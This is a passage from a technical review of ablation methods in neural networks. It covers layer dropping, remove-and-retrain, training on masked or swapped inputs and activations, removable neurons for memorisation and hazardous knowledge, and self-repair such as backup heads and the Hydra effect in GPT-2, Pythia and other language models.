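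Layer dropping could also protect a network against deletions by making it rely more on some layers and less on others. Elhoushi and colleagues used higher drop rates in later layers to make the model rely on them less, and stochastic depth also drops later blocks more often. If the network comes to rely mostly on its early blocks, deleting late blocks does little harm because they contribute little. This would be neither redundancy nor a learned response to missing blocks. Such a network's performance should drop more than an ordinary network's when it loses an early block, which researchers could check with the single-block deletions that Veit and colleagues used.

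Korol and colleagues' network kept over 80% accuracy with 36 blocks missing, which is far above chance, so a good fallback answer can't explain their results. It is still unclear whether the surviving blocks duplicate what the missing ones did or had always contributed most to the network's accuracy.

### Large language models trained without layer dropping

Elhoushi and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used layer dropping to train decoder-only models, the type of transformer behind most current language models. Most released models were therefore probably never trained with layers missing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats Veit and colleagues' experiment on a transformer and finds that only the first layer is crucial.

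Lad and colleagues measured the effect in more detail on a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy after a deletion or swap. The first layer was again the exception, and losing it made predictions close to random. Lad and colleagues think the first layer works more like an extension of the embedding, so without it the later layers receive activations far outside their normal range.

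GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout made GPT-2 more redundant, but they note that its layers have fewer parameters. Dividing total parameters by the number of layers gives about 31 million for the largest GPT-2 and 58 million for the Pythia model of similar size. Pythia also runs attention and MLP in parallel, while GPT-2 runs them in sequence. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of dropout. If dropout is responsible, it can't simply be because GPT-2 was trained with layers missing, since ordinary dropout practically never removes a whole layer.

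Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia, while GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Dropout doesn't reorder layers, so training with zeroed activations is unlikely to explain GPT-2's advantage. Redundancy might explain it, but so might the other differences between the two model families.

Deletion also works in much larger models, at least on some tests. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) concludes from open models with 2.7 billion to 70 billion parameters that the deeper layers are not critical for storing knowledge. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) uses more demanding tests and finds clearer limits. It reports that pruned models stayed well below the intact model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, even after full retraining on solutions that the models had generated themselves.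 Layers that seem dispensable on short answers can therefore have functions that the other layers don't easily replace.

*Scalpel and Brush* (2026) used an even stricter test on a small language model. An AI agent had to remove as many layers as possible without lowering BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, by more than 0.01 on any type of task. It could change up to 131,072 of the remaining weights to repair the damage. The agent succeeded in removing one layer but not two. Without repair, removing even the least damaging layer exceeded the limit, though by only 0.0005, and removing two layers lowered the score on one type of task by 0.08 to 0.15.

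The much greater loss from deleting two layers could mean that each can partly replace the other, but the second layer may also have been more important on its own. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the loss from deleting each layer separately. In one successful repair, the agent changed 130,560 weights in the layer before the deleted one, equal to 0.3% of the 46.8 million parameters it had removed. That small change was enough to meet the limit because the deleted layer was already nearly dispensable for these tasks. This doesn't show that the neighbouring layer had been doing the same computation before the repair.

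### What deletion leaves untested

Deleting a layer is zero ablation, so it removes the layer's average output as well as the part that varies with the input. If a layer always adds roughly the same large vector, deleting it shifts the input of every later layer, which can seriously harm performance even though the deletion removes hardly any information about the text.

Another repair in *Scalpel and Brush* suggests that such shifts matter. The agent adjusted the normalisation gains of the remaining layers instead of changing the neighbouring layer. These gains scale the values that each layer reads from the residual stream, and the agent explained that they determine how strongly each layer writes into the shifted stream. Adjusting them can correct the scale of what the layers do, but it can't restore detailed information that only the missing layer had computed.

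Lad and colleagues considered mean ablation, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had proposed for layers, but chose zero ablation so that they could compare deleting layers with swapping them. Veit, Korol, Fan and their colleagues also removed the blocks' contributions outright. McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation, but they had no matching model trained with layer dropping. Researchers could test whether layer dropping protects against more than missing layers by applying mean and resample ablation to whole blocks in the paired networks that Veit and Korol and their colleagues trained with and without layer dropping.

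## Networks trained on purpose with the ablation used later

LayerDrop and LayerSkip prepare a network for deletions that engineers want to make later. Other researchers have used the same idea to make a measurement fairer. They train a network with the same replacement they will later use to test it, so that unfamiliar inputs or activations can't explain the result. An ablation used in training should measure only the information it removes. But the training produces a different network, which has learned to do without the missing part, so testing it may not show what the original relied on.

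### Retraining on images with pixels removed

Most of this work ablates inputs rather than units. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tests methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a network's answer. The usual test removes the top-ranked pixels and measures the loss of accuracy. But an image with missing pixels looks unlike any training image, and this difference could itself cause the loss. The paper's alternative, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces a chosen share of the pixels in every training and test image with the average value of each colour channel. It then trains new networks from random weights on the altered images and measures their accuracy.

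ResNet-50, a residual image network, reached 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs. When a random 90% of pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.53% with it. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give about 0.1%, so guessing can't explain the higher figure. The remaining tenth of the pixels must have contained most of the information needed for the task. Hooker and colleagues suggest that many pixels are redundant because pixels in an image are correlated.

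That redundancy is in the images, though, and the original network couldn't use it. Given the same share of pixels, it classified one image in 200 correctly. Retraining shows what a network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network had learned. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different model from the one whose pixel rankings they started with. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates the key features of a dataset more than it measures one model.

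In a test on artificial data in the ROAR paper, Hooker and colleagues gave a linear model 16 inputs, only four of which contained the signal that determined the label. All 16 also contained a shared random disturbance, in different proportions. They removed the 12 inputs without the signal first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They regard the early fall as an error of the test without retraining. But the original model could use those 12 inputs, because they reveal the disturbance, which it can subtract from the other four.

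For example, suppose a model has three inputs, x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η − z and x₃ = η, where z is the signal and η is the disturbance. The model can recover z by computing x₁ − x₃. If a researcher then sets x₃ to zero, the output becomes z + η and accuracy falls, even though x₃ contains no information about z. A model retrained without x₃ can compute (x₁ − x₂)/2, which also equals z, so it loses no accuracy. Retraining therefore hides the first model's dependence on x₃, because the task doesn't require that input.

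It can also make large damage misleading. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, erased a random half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the erased pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a single rectangle, though neither choice used any knowledge of a network. They also blurred the importance maps that several methods produce. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as a better ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons.

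### One network for whole and partial texts

Using the same network for both the task and the test avoids the problem of a second network. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trained text classifiers this way. To each training batch, they added a copy of every text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This method, which they call Counterfactual Training, lowered accuracy on whole texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

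They compared five ways of removing a token: deleting it, setting its embedding to zero, replacing it with BERT's mask token, hiding it from attention, and averaging the predictions over words that a language model would put in its place. Ordinary models lost much less accuracy with some methods than with others. On film reviews, BERT lost up to 10.45 points more accuracy with zeros than with the mask token. This may be partly because BERT's pretraining consists largely of predicting words hidden by that token. Plausible substitute words were often more than ten points worse than the best method, so a realistic replacement can still lower accuracy a lot.

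Counterfactual Training raised accuracy on partial texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly erased the differences between the four replacements that Hase and colleagues used in training. They left out substitute words because of the computation required. The removed words were the same for each replacement, so much of the damage in ordinary models came from how they handled the replacement.

Strange inputs can also make a network look more robust than it is. Hase and colleagues searched for the words that mattered most to a prediction. In one search, they tried many random selections of words and kept the best. They scored each selection by how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell when only those words remained, and how much it fell when those words were removed. SNLI asks how two sentences are logically related, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

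| Confidence lost, in percentage points | Ordinary training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, only the selected words remain | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| SNLI, the selected words are gone | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ, only the selected words remain | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| BoolQ, the selected words are gone | 55.8 | 31.6 |

On SNLI, the ordinary model became slightly more confident after losing at least half of the words. After Counterfactual Training, the best selection of the same size lost 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues explain that selections that push confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar. The ordinary model's apparent robustness was therefore partly an accident, which is good evidence that making the inputs familiar is a remedy. However, a search exploits such accidents more than random removal would, and there was no similar reversal on BoolQ.

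Hase and colleagues also state the objection that if the partial texts had been familiar to the model, "we would be talking about a different model". For any one trained model, we know why its confidence fell, because the researcher replaced some words and changed nothing else. Hase and colleagues still recommend the training, because a model's response to inputs it never met in training depends heavily on its starting weights and other incidental choices, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. This is a good argument for building a model with Counterfactual Training and then explaining that model, but it doesn't justify applying the explanation to a model trained without it.

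### A copy that imitates the original

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, tried to stay closer to the original by training a copy to imitate it. A vision transformer typically cuts an image into 196 patches and treats them as tokens. The Shapley value of a patch is the average change in the prediction when that patch joins a set of other patches. If v(s) is the prediction with only the patches in set s visible, and d is the number of patches, the value of patch i is

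φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(s with i) − v(s)] / C(d − 1, |s|)

where the sum runs over all sets s without i, and C(d − 1, |s|) is the number of such sets of the same size. The calculation gives equal weight to every set size, so it needs sensible predictions even for images with nearly all their patches missing.

Most ways of removing patches worked well when fewer than 25% were missing. As more were removed, ordinary models' predictions moved further from their predictions for the full image. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of each classifier on images with a random number of patches missing, training it to reproduce the original's prediction for the full image. Fine-tuning worked about equally well whether they hid patches from attention or set them to zero. In the ideal case, the copy outputs the average of the original's predictions over all images that share the visible patches,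 which is the best possible guess at the original's prediction for the full image.

Even a perfect copy of this kind can rely on things that the original ignored. Suppose two patches always have the same value, 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the original outputs the value of the first patch. For an image in which both are 1, the predictions are:

| Visible patches | Original, missing patches set to zero | Ideal copy |
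|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the original network, the first patch has a Shapley value of 1 and the second has 0. In the copy, each has ½, because the copy learned to use the second patch when the first is missing. The copy's robustness to losing either patch is real redundancy, but the training created it, and the original would fail without the first patch.

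How the evaluating network is trained can change which explanation method seems best. Covert and colleagues removed the patches that different methods ranked highest. Their own method, which uses Shapley values, did best when they measured the damage with the fine-tuned classifier or with a separate network trained on partial images. Several other methods beat it under ROAR-style retraining. They suspect that the retrained networks had learned to use the shape and position of the holes, which can reveal the missing object. When they retrained without position information, their method again caused the fastest drop in performance for small numbers of patches. Random dropout gives no such clue, because it chooses what to remove independently of the input.

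### Training on activations from another input

Interchange intervention training exposes a network to a form of resample ablation of its internal activations during training. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) start with a simple program that solves the task and pair each of its variables with a group of the network's activations. They run the network on one input but replace one of these groups with its values from another input. They train the network to give the same answer as the program does when the matching variable is swapped in the same way.

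Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. One hidden unit computes 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, the other computes 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the output is "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The network is correct on all four possible inputs. On the input (1, 0), the first unit outputs 0.45, and on (0, 1), the second unit outputs 0.5. Inserting the 0.45 while the network processes (0, 1) creates a pair of values that no ordinary input produces. Their sum is 0.95, so the network answers "false". The same swap in the program puts a 1 in both variables, so the program answers "true".

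The network gave the wrong answer on six of the 32 possible swaps, an interchange accuracy of 81.25%. A single weight update on one swap raised this to 100% and left the answers to all four ordinary inputs unchanged. The 100% score describes the updated network, and nobody could infer the original network's failures from it. This is true even if those failures were due to unfamiliarity. Defenders of that explanation can point out that the first unit already carried x₁, and that the swaps failed only because an unfamiliar combination fell just short of the threshold, which the update corrected.

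In a larger test, the change involved much more than tolerance for unusual combinations. The network received images of four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three it had to identify. The test images contained digits in positions where they had never been the correct answer during training.

| Training | Correct answers, test images | Interchange accuracy, training images | Interchange accuracy, test images |
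|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| With swapped activations | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| With swapped parts of images | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |

Training on swaps evidently taught the network a more general way of solving the task. A network can also answer correctly without having this structure. In a test of logical relations between sentences, Geiger and colleagues found that a BERT model trained on recombined sentences answered perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy, while their own method brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), a later medical use of the method, describes the structure as something training can impose on a network. This is useful for building a network with a known structure, but it is a serious problem for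 anyone trying to discover the structure that ordinary training produced.

Dropout rewards a network for keeping its original answer when a value is missing, whereas interchange training rewards it for changing its answer whenever the program's answer changes. If the correct digit is a 3 and a researcher swaps in the activations for a 7, the trained network should output 7. Resample ablation would then lower its accuracy on the original question more reliably than before interchange training, even though the replacement is now familiar. Familiarity with an ablation therefore makes a network robust to it only if training rewarded the network for keeping its answer.

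### Neurons masked so that they can be removed

Some language models are deliberately trained with certain neurons masked on some texts, so that developers can delete those neurons later. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) wanted a model to learn from repeated texts without memorising them word for word. They kept 70% of the MLP neurons active on every text and put the other 30% in a pool. Each text had a fixed identifier that activated 30% of the pool and masked the rest, so the same neurons were active every time that text appeared. After training, they removed the entire pool.

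In a small model trained on children's stories, removing the neurons raised the loss on repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had never memorised them. Performance on new stories stayed close to that of an ordinarily trained model. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the removal closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated texts and the loss on new ones. The ablation therefore harmed performance on repeated text while barely affecting new text, so it could still reveal the loss of specific information in a network trained with missing neurons.

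A comparison method shows that practising the ablation during training mattered. In this method, Ghosal and colleagues let repeated texts update only the designated neurons but kept every neuron active throughout training. Removing the designated neurons then harmed performance on new text, and the harm grew as training went on. They prove for a simplified network that the other neurons adapt to the output of the designated ones even when the two groups learn from different texts. Storing memorised text in separate neurons was therefore not enough to make those neurons removable without harm. The two methods also differ in which texts the shared neurons learn from, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of masking.

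The neurons assigned to a repeated text, however, had always been active on that text during training. The network had trained without them only on other texts, so the higher loss on repeated texts could include some shock as well as lost information. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, faced the same ambiguity and found a way to test it. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model for knowledge of biology. Training on biology articles updated only these parts, and on a tenth of all other text the researchers set them to zero, as they would after training.

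After the final removal, the model needed 350 steps of further training to recover its knowledge of biology, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology or related sciences. A model that was trained normally and then had its knowledge suppressed with a method called RMU needed only 50. If the removal had disturbed the model but left its knowledge in place, a little training should have been enough to restore it. The speed of relearning is therefore a useful check on whether an ablation removed information, and it works even if the model was not trained with that ablation on the texts in question.

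Knowledge can also survive ablation because other parts of the network hold it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge that a model has already learned into new, removable experts. Experts are alternative MLPs, of which the model uses only a few for each token. When the method only restricted which parts could learn from hazardous texts, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a test with four options per question, with the new experts removed. Guessing would score about 25%, so the original experts must have kept much of the knowledge.

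### Means and resampled values can become familiar too

Training can accustom a network to mean ablation or resample ablation. Hooker and colleagues trained networks to handle mean values in their inputs, and Geiger and colleagues trained them to handle activations from other inputs. These replacements are useful for testing a network trained with dropout only because dropout never inserts them. Before relying on them, researchers need to check that no other part of training, including fine-tuning, inserted them.

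Training on plausible values should still give less protection than training on zeros when the correct answer stays the same, as in the worked example with one and two copies. None of these experiments tests that prediction. Hase and colleagues trained separate models for each replacement, and Covert and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies for hidden and zeroed patches. Testing each model with the replacements it was not trained on would show whether training on one kind of removal carries over to others. If it does, good performance under mean or resample ablation would be weaker evidence of redundancy than the worked example suggests.

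The objection that training changed the network being studied is weaker for a network that had dropout from the start, because there is no earlier network to misrepresent. The objection applies again when researchers add dropout afterwards or extend the result to networks trained without it. A model fine-tuned with missing heads may have learned to read a second source that it previously ignored, like the copy in the two-patch example.

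## Self-repair in language models trained with and without dropout

When a researcher ablates part of a language model, later parts sometimes change what they add to the output and make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small and suggested that dropout had caused it. Other researchers have since found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Dropout may still make it stronger, but the models compared so far also differ in many other ways.

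### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. To measure how strongly GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

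Wang and colleagues then simultaneously mean-ablated all three heads that copy the correct name. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4. Several later heads that had contributed little to the answer became the main contributors. They picked out the eight with the largest effects and called them backup heads.

Before the ablation, four of these heads already worked much like the three ablated heads. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to follow the subject of each clause. Two other heads, which lower the correct name's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation, and one of them began to raise it.

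This is good evidence of redundancy on the name task. The averages contained no information about which name was correct, and a model that could only guess between the two names would have had an average logit difference of about zero. Other components must therefore have provided that information. Exposure to zeroed activations during training is an unlikely explanation, because the ablation didn't insert any zeros.

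Dropout could still have created the redundancy. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that "this compensation phenomenon is caused by the use of dropout during training", which had optimised the model for "robustness to dysfunctional parts", but they added that the origin of the effect needed more work. This is plausible because attention dropout can cut a focused head's link to the name, so training would reward a second head that could supply the name. If dropout is the whole explanation, though, models trained without it should have no backup heads.

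### An informal test in GPT-Neo

In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda discussed the paper with Wang and two co-authors, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien. Conmy said that GPT-Neo, an open model available in about the same size as GPT-2 small, seemed to have some backup heads too. In an exchange on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Arora recalled that GPT-Neo was trained without dropout and wrote that he wouldn't expect backup heads in such a model (*All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*). Nanda shared the intuition that backup heads should come from dropout.

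Conmy replied with a test of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time. He gave GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. At token 13, which repeats token 3, an induction head attends to token 4, which is also the correct next token. Four heads in layer 6 had this attention pattern. Ablating one of them, head 6.1, increased the model's loss, while ablating the other three decreased it. But once head 6.1 was ablated, ablating the other three increased the loss, so they were useful only in its absence. Conmy's impression was that compensation still occurs without dropout, "just to a lesser extent".

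Unlike GPT-2's backup heads, the other three heads didn't start doing a new job when head 6.1 was ablated. All four heads are in the same layer and read the same input, so ablating one can't change the outputs of the others. The change must come from later layers, and Conmy guessed that the model could use the three outputs differently when head 6.1 was missing. The three heads apparently carried overlapping information.

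The test is suggestive at best. It covers one layer of one model on artificial text. Conmy gave no matching measurement for GPT-2, so "a lesser extent" is only an impression. The claim that GPT-Neo was trained without dropout also rests on Arora's memory.

### The Hydra effect in a model without dropout

McGrath and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. Their Chinchilla-type model was trained without dropout or layer dropping. They gave it 1,209 prompts that end just before a fact, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they resample-ablated each attention layer and each MLP, one at a time.

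They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, because changes in later layers offset part of the loss. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also use the ablated layer's output.

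To measure this response, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an ablated attention layer had added 2 to the preferred token's logit, later changes would restore about 1.4, and the logit would fall by about 0.6.

The response was also very predictable at some depths. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later response across prompts. This figure does not measure how much of the loss the response restored.

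When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before. In their examples, this was layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. They also found that late MLPs did less erasure, their term for the way these MLPs normally lower the preferred token's logit.

Only the first part suggests redundancy. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, so that together they add 0.3. Ablating the attention layer also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The drop is small because the MLP was already cancelling most of the layer's contribution, not because another component supplied the missing information.

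Attention layers account for more of the response to early ablations, and MLPs for more of the response to late ones. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs erasing less. The 92% figure is therefore mainly evidence of reduced erasure, not of backup attention heads.

### What the result disproves

McGrath and colleagues show that self-repair can arise without dropout, so finding it in a model is no evidence that dropout produced it. They write that they "disprove" the hypothesis that dropout is responsible for self-repair, but Wang and colleagues proposed dropout as a cause of what they saw in GPT-2, and an effect can have different causes in different models. Dropout may still have given GPT-2 more or better backup heads.

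The two experiments also measured different things. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on questions of fact, while Wang and colleagues ablated three heads on a task of choosing the correct name. Their percentages can't be compared directly, because the 5% loss in GPT-2 is a share of the model's whole preference for the correct name, while the 70% repair in the Chinchilla-type model is a share of what the ablated layer contributed. GPT-2's logit difference fell by about 0.18. If the three heads had directly contributed 1 to it, the model would have restored 82% of their contribution, and if they had contributed 2, it would have restored 91%.

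Learning to handle zeroed activations during training can't explain self-repair in the Chinchilla-type model, because training never zeroed its activations and resample ablation didn't insert zeros either. Redundancy is the obvious candidate for explaining the part of the response that came from other attention layers. However, McGrath and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the later attention layer replaces the missing information or only its effect on the logit. They suggest ablating several layers together to find out.

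### Copy suppression with and without dropout

In GPT-2 small, part of the self-repair comes from a process that is also useful when nothing has been ablated. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7, one of the two heads that lower the correct name's score in the name task. On ordinary text, the head mainly reduces indiscriminate copying. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, it attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components may predict "love" again, and lowering its logit makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect remained.

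Copy suppression leads to self-repair because ablating the heads that copy the correct name leaves the two suppressing heads with less to suppress, so they lower that name's score less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the name task to these two heads. Like erasure in the Chinchilla-type model, this part of the self-repair involves no second source for the answer.

The backup heads work differently. They attend less to a name when the main heads are copying it, and more when the main heads are ablated. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the main heads' prediction of the name causes this drop in attention. They removed the part of the main heads' output that represents the predicted name before it reached the backup heads, but most of the backup heads changed very little. Some other part of the output must therefore matter, but they don't know which.

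McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which they describe as trained without dropout, though it was weaker there than in GPT-2. Dropout might explain the difference, but Pythia also lacks tied embeddings, so the comparison can't show which one matters. A model with tied embeddings uses the same table of numbers to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. This biases it toward predicting the current token again, and suppressing heads could form to counteract that. The strongest suppressing heads they found were in GPT-2 small and a set of GPT models from Stanford, all of which have tied embeddings.

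### Single heads in three model families

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on general text rather than on one narrow task. They ablated single attention heads in several Pythia and GPT-2 models and in Llama-7B, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They used a million tokens for most of the models.

They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Each head contributes strongly to only a small share of tokens, so they average self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect is largest.

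All three families, including the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, showed self-repair for many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect was almost useless for predicting how much the logit would change.

Some of this self-repair comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits, and some comes from a few MLP neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of the most important neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, much like the erasing MLPs in the Chinchilla-type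 model. Different neurons did this on different text. When a head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model was ablated, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

The survey adds to the evidence that self-repair doesn't require dropout. Earlier evidence came from ablating whole layers on factual prompts, while the survey covers single heads and general text. It doesn't show how much dropout adds to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda plotted self-repair for each model, but they weren't testing dropout, and heads within a model varied so much that an average for each model family would mean little.

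### Why a model might repair itself without dropout

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect puzzling because it seems to waste parameters on protecting a model against ablations that never happen in normal use. They suggest that training might sometimes break a component, causing a kind of "natural dropout". Components that can compensate would then be useful during training. They stress that this is a conjecture.

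Results from Pythia models give some support to the first half of the idea. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed attention heads in these models through training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. In general, as heads lost a function, others took it over, and the model's performance on the task stayed stable. Components can therefore lose their function during training without dropout.

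It is less clear that a model learns to compensate from such losses. For most of training, the saved versions of Pythia are 1,000 updates apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so a replacement head could have been ready when the first one stopped, or it could have learned the first head's function in the updates that followed. That head could also have lost its function because another head had made it unnecessary. Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that self-repair helps keep performance stable, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

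Rushing and Nanda discuss an explanation of self-repair that doesn't depend on dropping parts of the network during training. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream carries a rough prediction, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads may be able to copy a name, and the first suitable one usually does so and leaves a signal that the name has been copied. If a researcher ablates that head, the information that a name is needed is still in the residual stream, and a later head can act on it. On this view, backup heads correct earlier layers' errors on ordinary text, so their parameters aren't wasted.

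Several observations fit this account. GPT-2's backup heads are mostly in later layers than the heads they replace, and they copy names on some ordinary text even when no heads have been ablated. The backup heads also copied names when researchers gave them the residual stream that the main heads normally read. In GPT-2 medium, adding three times a head's own output to its input reduced the head's direct effect, as one would expect if that output signalled that the task had already been done.

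However, Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative and mention evidence against it. In their informal experience, models don't repair the loss of induction heads, which is hard to reconcile with Conmy's test in GPT-Neo. Neither observation is systematic enough to settle the question. Dropout could also strengthen iterative inference, since it adds random errors to the residual stream during training, giving later layers more to correct. The hypothesis therefore explains why self-repair can exist without dropout, but is also compatible with more self-repair in GPT-2.

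### Why comparing model families isn't enough

The evidence so far comes from models with different training, ablated in different ways.

| Model | Dropout in training | Ablated part | Value put in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.1 | Three heads together | Average | Logit difference 5% lower |
| GPT-Neo | None, as Arora recalled | Induction heads in one layer | Not given in Conmy's comment | Three heads useful only without a fourth |
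| Chinchilla-type, 7 billion parameters | None | Whole layers | Values from other prompts | About 70% of the lost logit restored at middle layers |
| Pythia | None | Single heads | Values from other text | Partial and variable repair |
| Llama-7B | None reported | Single heads | Values from other text | Partial and variable repair |

Using the same ablation everywhere would remove only some of the differences, because the architecture alone can determine which parts can respond. When a head in the last layer is removed, the last MLP can respond in GPT-2, but only the final normalisation can in Pythia, where attention and MLP run in parallel. If GPT-2 repaired the loss more fully, its architecture could easily be the reason.

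Models can also solve the same task in different ways. In GPT-2, copy suppression lowers the correct name's score. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia it lowers the score of the wrong name, which occurs more often in the sentence, and so helps the model answer correctly. If an ablation weakens copy suppression, the change would tend to help GPT-2 and harm Pythia. The two families could therefore show very different amounts of self-repair on the name task even if dropout had no effect on either.

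GPT-Neo shows that matching the number of parameters isn't enough to make two models comparable. According to the Arora exchange, it does the name task by combining several MLPs, whereas GPT-2 relies mainly on attention heads. Nanda also found that GPT-Neo's token embeddings share a large constant part. Their average length is 11.4, and the length of their mean is 11. Differences in training text also complicate the comparison, since a model trained on more text with repeated names may well have more heads that can copy them.

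A proper test needs models that differ only in dropout, and no comparison of self-repair in such models seems to have appeared by October 2026. The matched BERT and Pythia models from the experiments on single-pass training would be suitable. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, also retrained a model of GPT-2 small's size without dropout, but to measure the effect on test loss.

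To compare self-repair in models trained with and without dropout, researchers would have to identify heads by what they do, because head 9 of layer 9 may copy names in one training run and do something else in another. They could then remove heads with similar direct effects and measure how much of each head's effect later components restore. They should count increased contributions from other heads separately from reduced erasure and changes in normalisation, since only the first suggests that another component can do the same job. They would need several pairs of models with different starting weights, because self-repair varies so much between heads.

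Released models allow a weaker test of the same idea. If GPT-2's backup heads exist because attention dropout often silences focused heads, GPT-2 should repair the loss of focused heads more fully than the loss of diffuse heads with the same direct effect. Focused heads might be easier to replace for other reasons, so the important test is whether the gap in repair between focused and diffuse heads is smaller in Pythia, as this idea predicts.

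## Zero, mean and resample ablation compared on the same networks

Researchers can avoid the differences between model families by applying several ablations to the same network. The architecture, weights and test inputs stay the same, and only the replacement value changes. If training with dropout has accustomed the network to zeros, zero ablation should do unusually little harm compared with mean and resample ablation. But zero ablation can also do little harm, or seem to, in networks trained without dropout.

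### Units that often output zero

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* compares zero and mean ablation in 11-layer image networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers ablated increasing numbers of feature maps, the grids of activations that each filter produces across an image. They set each map either to zero or to its mean, calculated separately for each position in the grid. Zeroing did significantly less damage, so they used it in all their other experiments.

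Dropout probably didn't cause this result, although familiarity with zeros would produce it. The paper's training details mention dropout only for the networks that learned handwritten digits. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they list the layer sizes, the strides and 100 passes through the images. The paper doesn't say that these networks had no dropout, but it gives a separate training length for the dropout networks, so an omission seems unlikely.

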